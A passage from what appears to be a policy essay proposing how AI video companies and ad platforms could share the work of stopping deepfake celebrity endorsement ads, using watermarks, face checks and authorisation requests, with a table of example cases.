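None of these companies can tell from the files alone whether Duarte agreed, so permission checks are best done by the company that would have to make the fewest. Suppose an AI video company makes 10 million clips a month, 100,000 of them show a public figure, and advertisers use 500 of those as endorsements. The video company would have to ask about all 100,000, mostly jokes, fan videos and private experiments, while the platforms that run the ads would have to ask about only 500. Platforms can also ask about ads made with open models or genuine footage, which no AI company handled. Brookman argues, though, that platforms in general have too little incentive to spend enough on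 protecting consumers.

### Dividing the work

A shared arrangement would give each company the part of the job that it has the information to do:

1. The AI company puts a hidden serial number in each clip and records which account made it.
2. The platform looks for marks in new ads, and for famous faces in ads for things that scammers favour, such as investments and health products.
3. If either check suggests that a real person is endorsing something, the platform holds the ad and asks for proof of authorisation, which it confirms with that person or an agent.
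4. If the proof fails, the platform rejects the ad and sends the serial number to the AI company, which can close the account, look for similar clips and keep the records for the police.

Google already accepts contracts as proof from suspended advertisers, so the main change would be to ask for them before the ad runs. A false face match would briefly delay an honest advertiser.

| Ad | What prompts the question | Likely result |
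|---|---|---|
| Duarte video with its mark | Face and mark | The platform stops it, and the AI company can trace the account |
| Duarte video from an open model | Face | The platform stops it but cannot trace it |
| Genuine Duarte interview with a false caption | Face | The platform stops it |
| The bank's licensed video | Face and mark | Duarte's agent confirms it, and it runs after a delay |
| Fake of the regional doctor, with its mark | Mark | The platform asks who she is |
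| Fake of the regional doctor from an open model | Nothing | The ad runs, unless review finds other signs of fraud |

Most of Duarte's protection comes from the platform's question, and the mark mainly helps investigators. The mark matters more for the doctor, whose face is not on the platform's list. The fraudster could answer that she is an invented character, as many presenters in AI-made ads are. The video company has evidence that this is false, because he uploaded her photographs. If the mark recorded that a clip was based on pictures of a person, the platform could detect the lie without receiving the pictures. California does not require marks to include this information.

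The platform should confirm the contract with someone other than the advertiser, who could forge it. Ads that may lawfully show famous people without their consent would need an exemption, and fraudsters would try to use it. Outsiders could check both halves of the arrangement with test ads, some marked and some not.

From 1 January 2027, California will require large online platforms to detect provenance data and show it to users. It will not require them to ask the advertiser whether the person in the video agreed.
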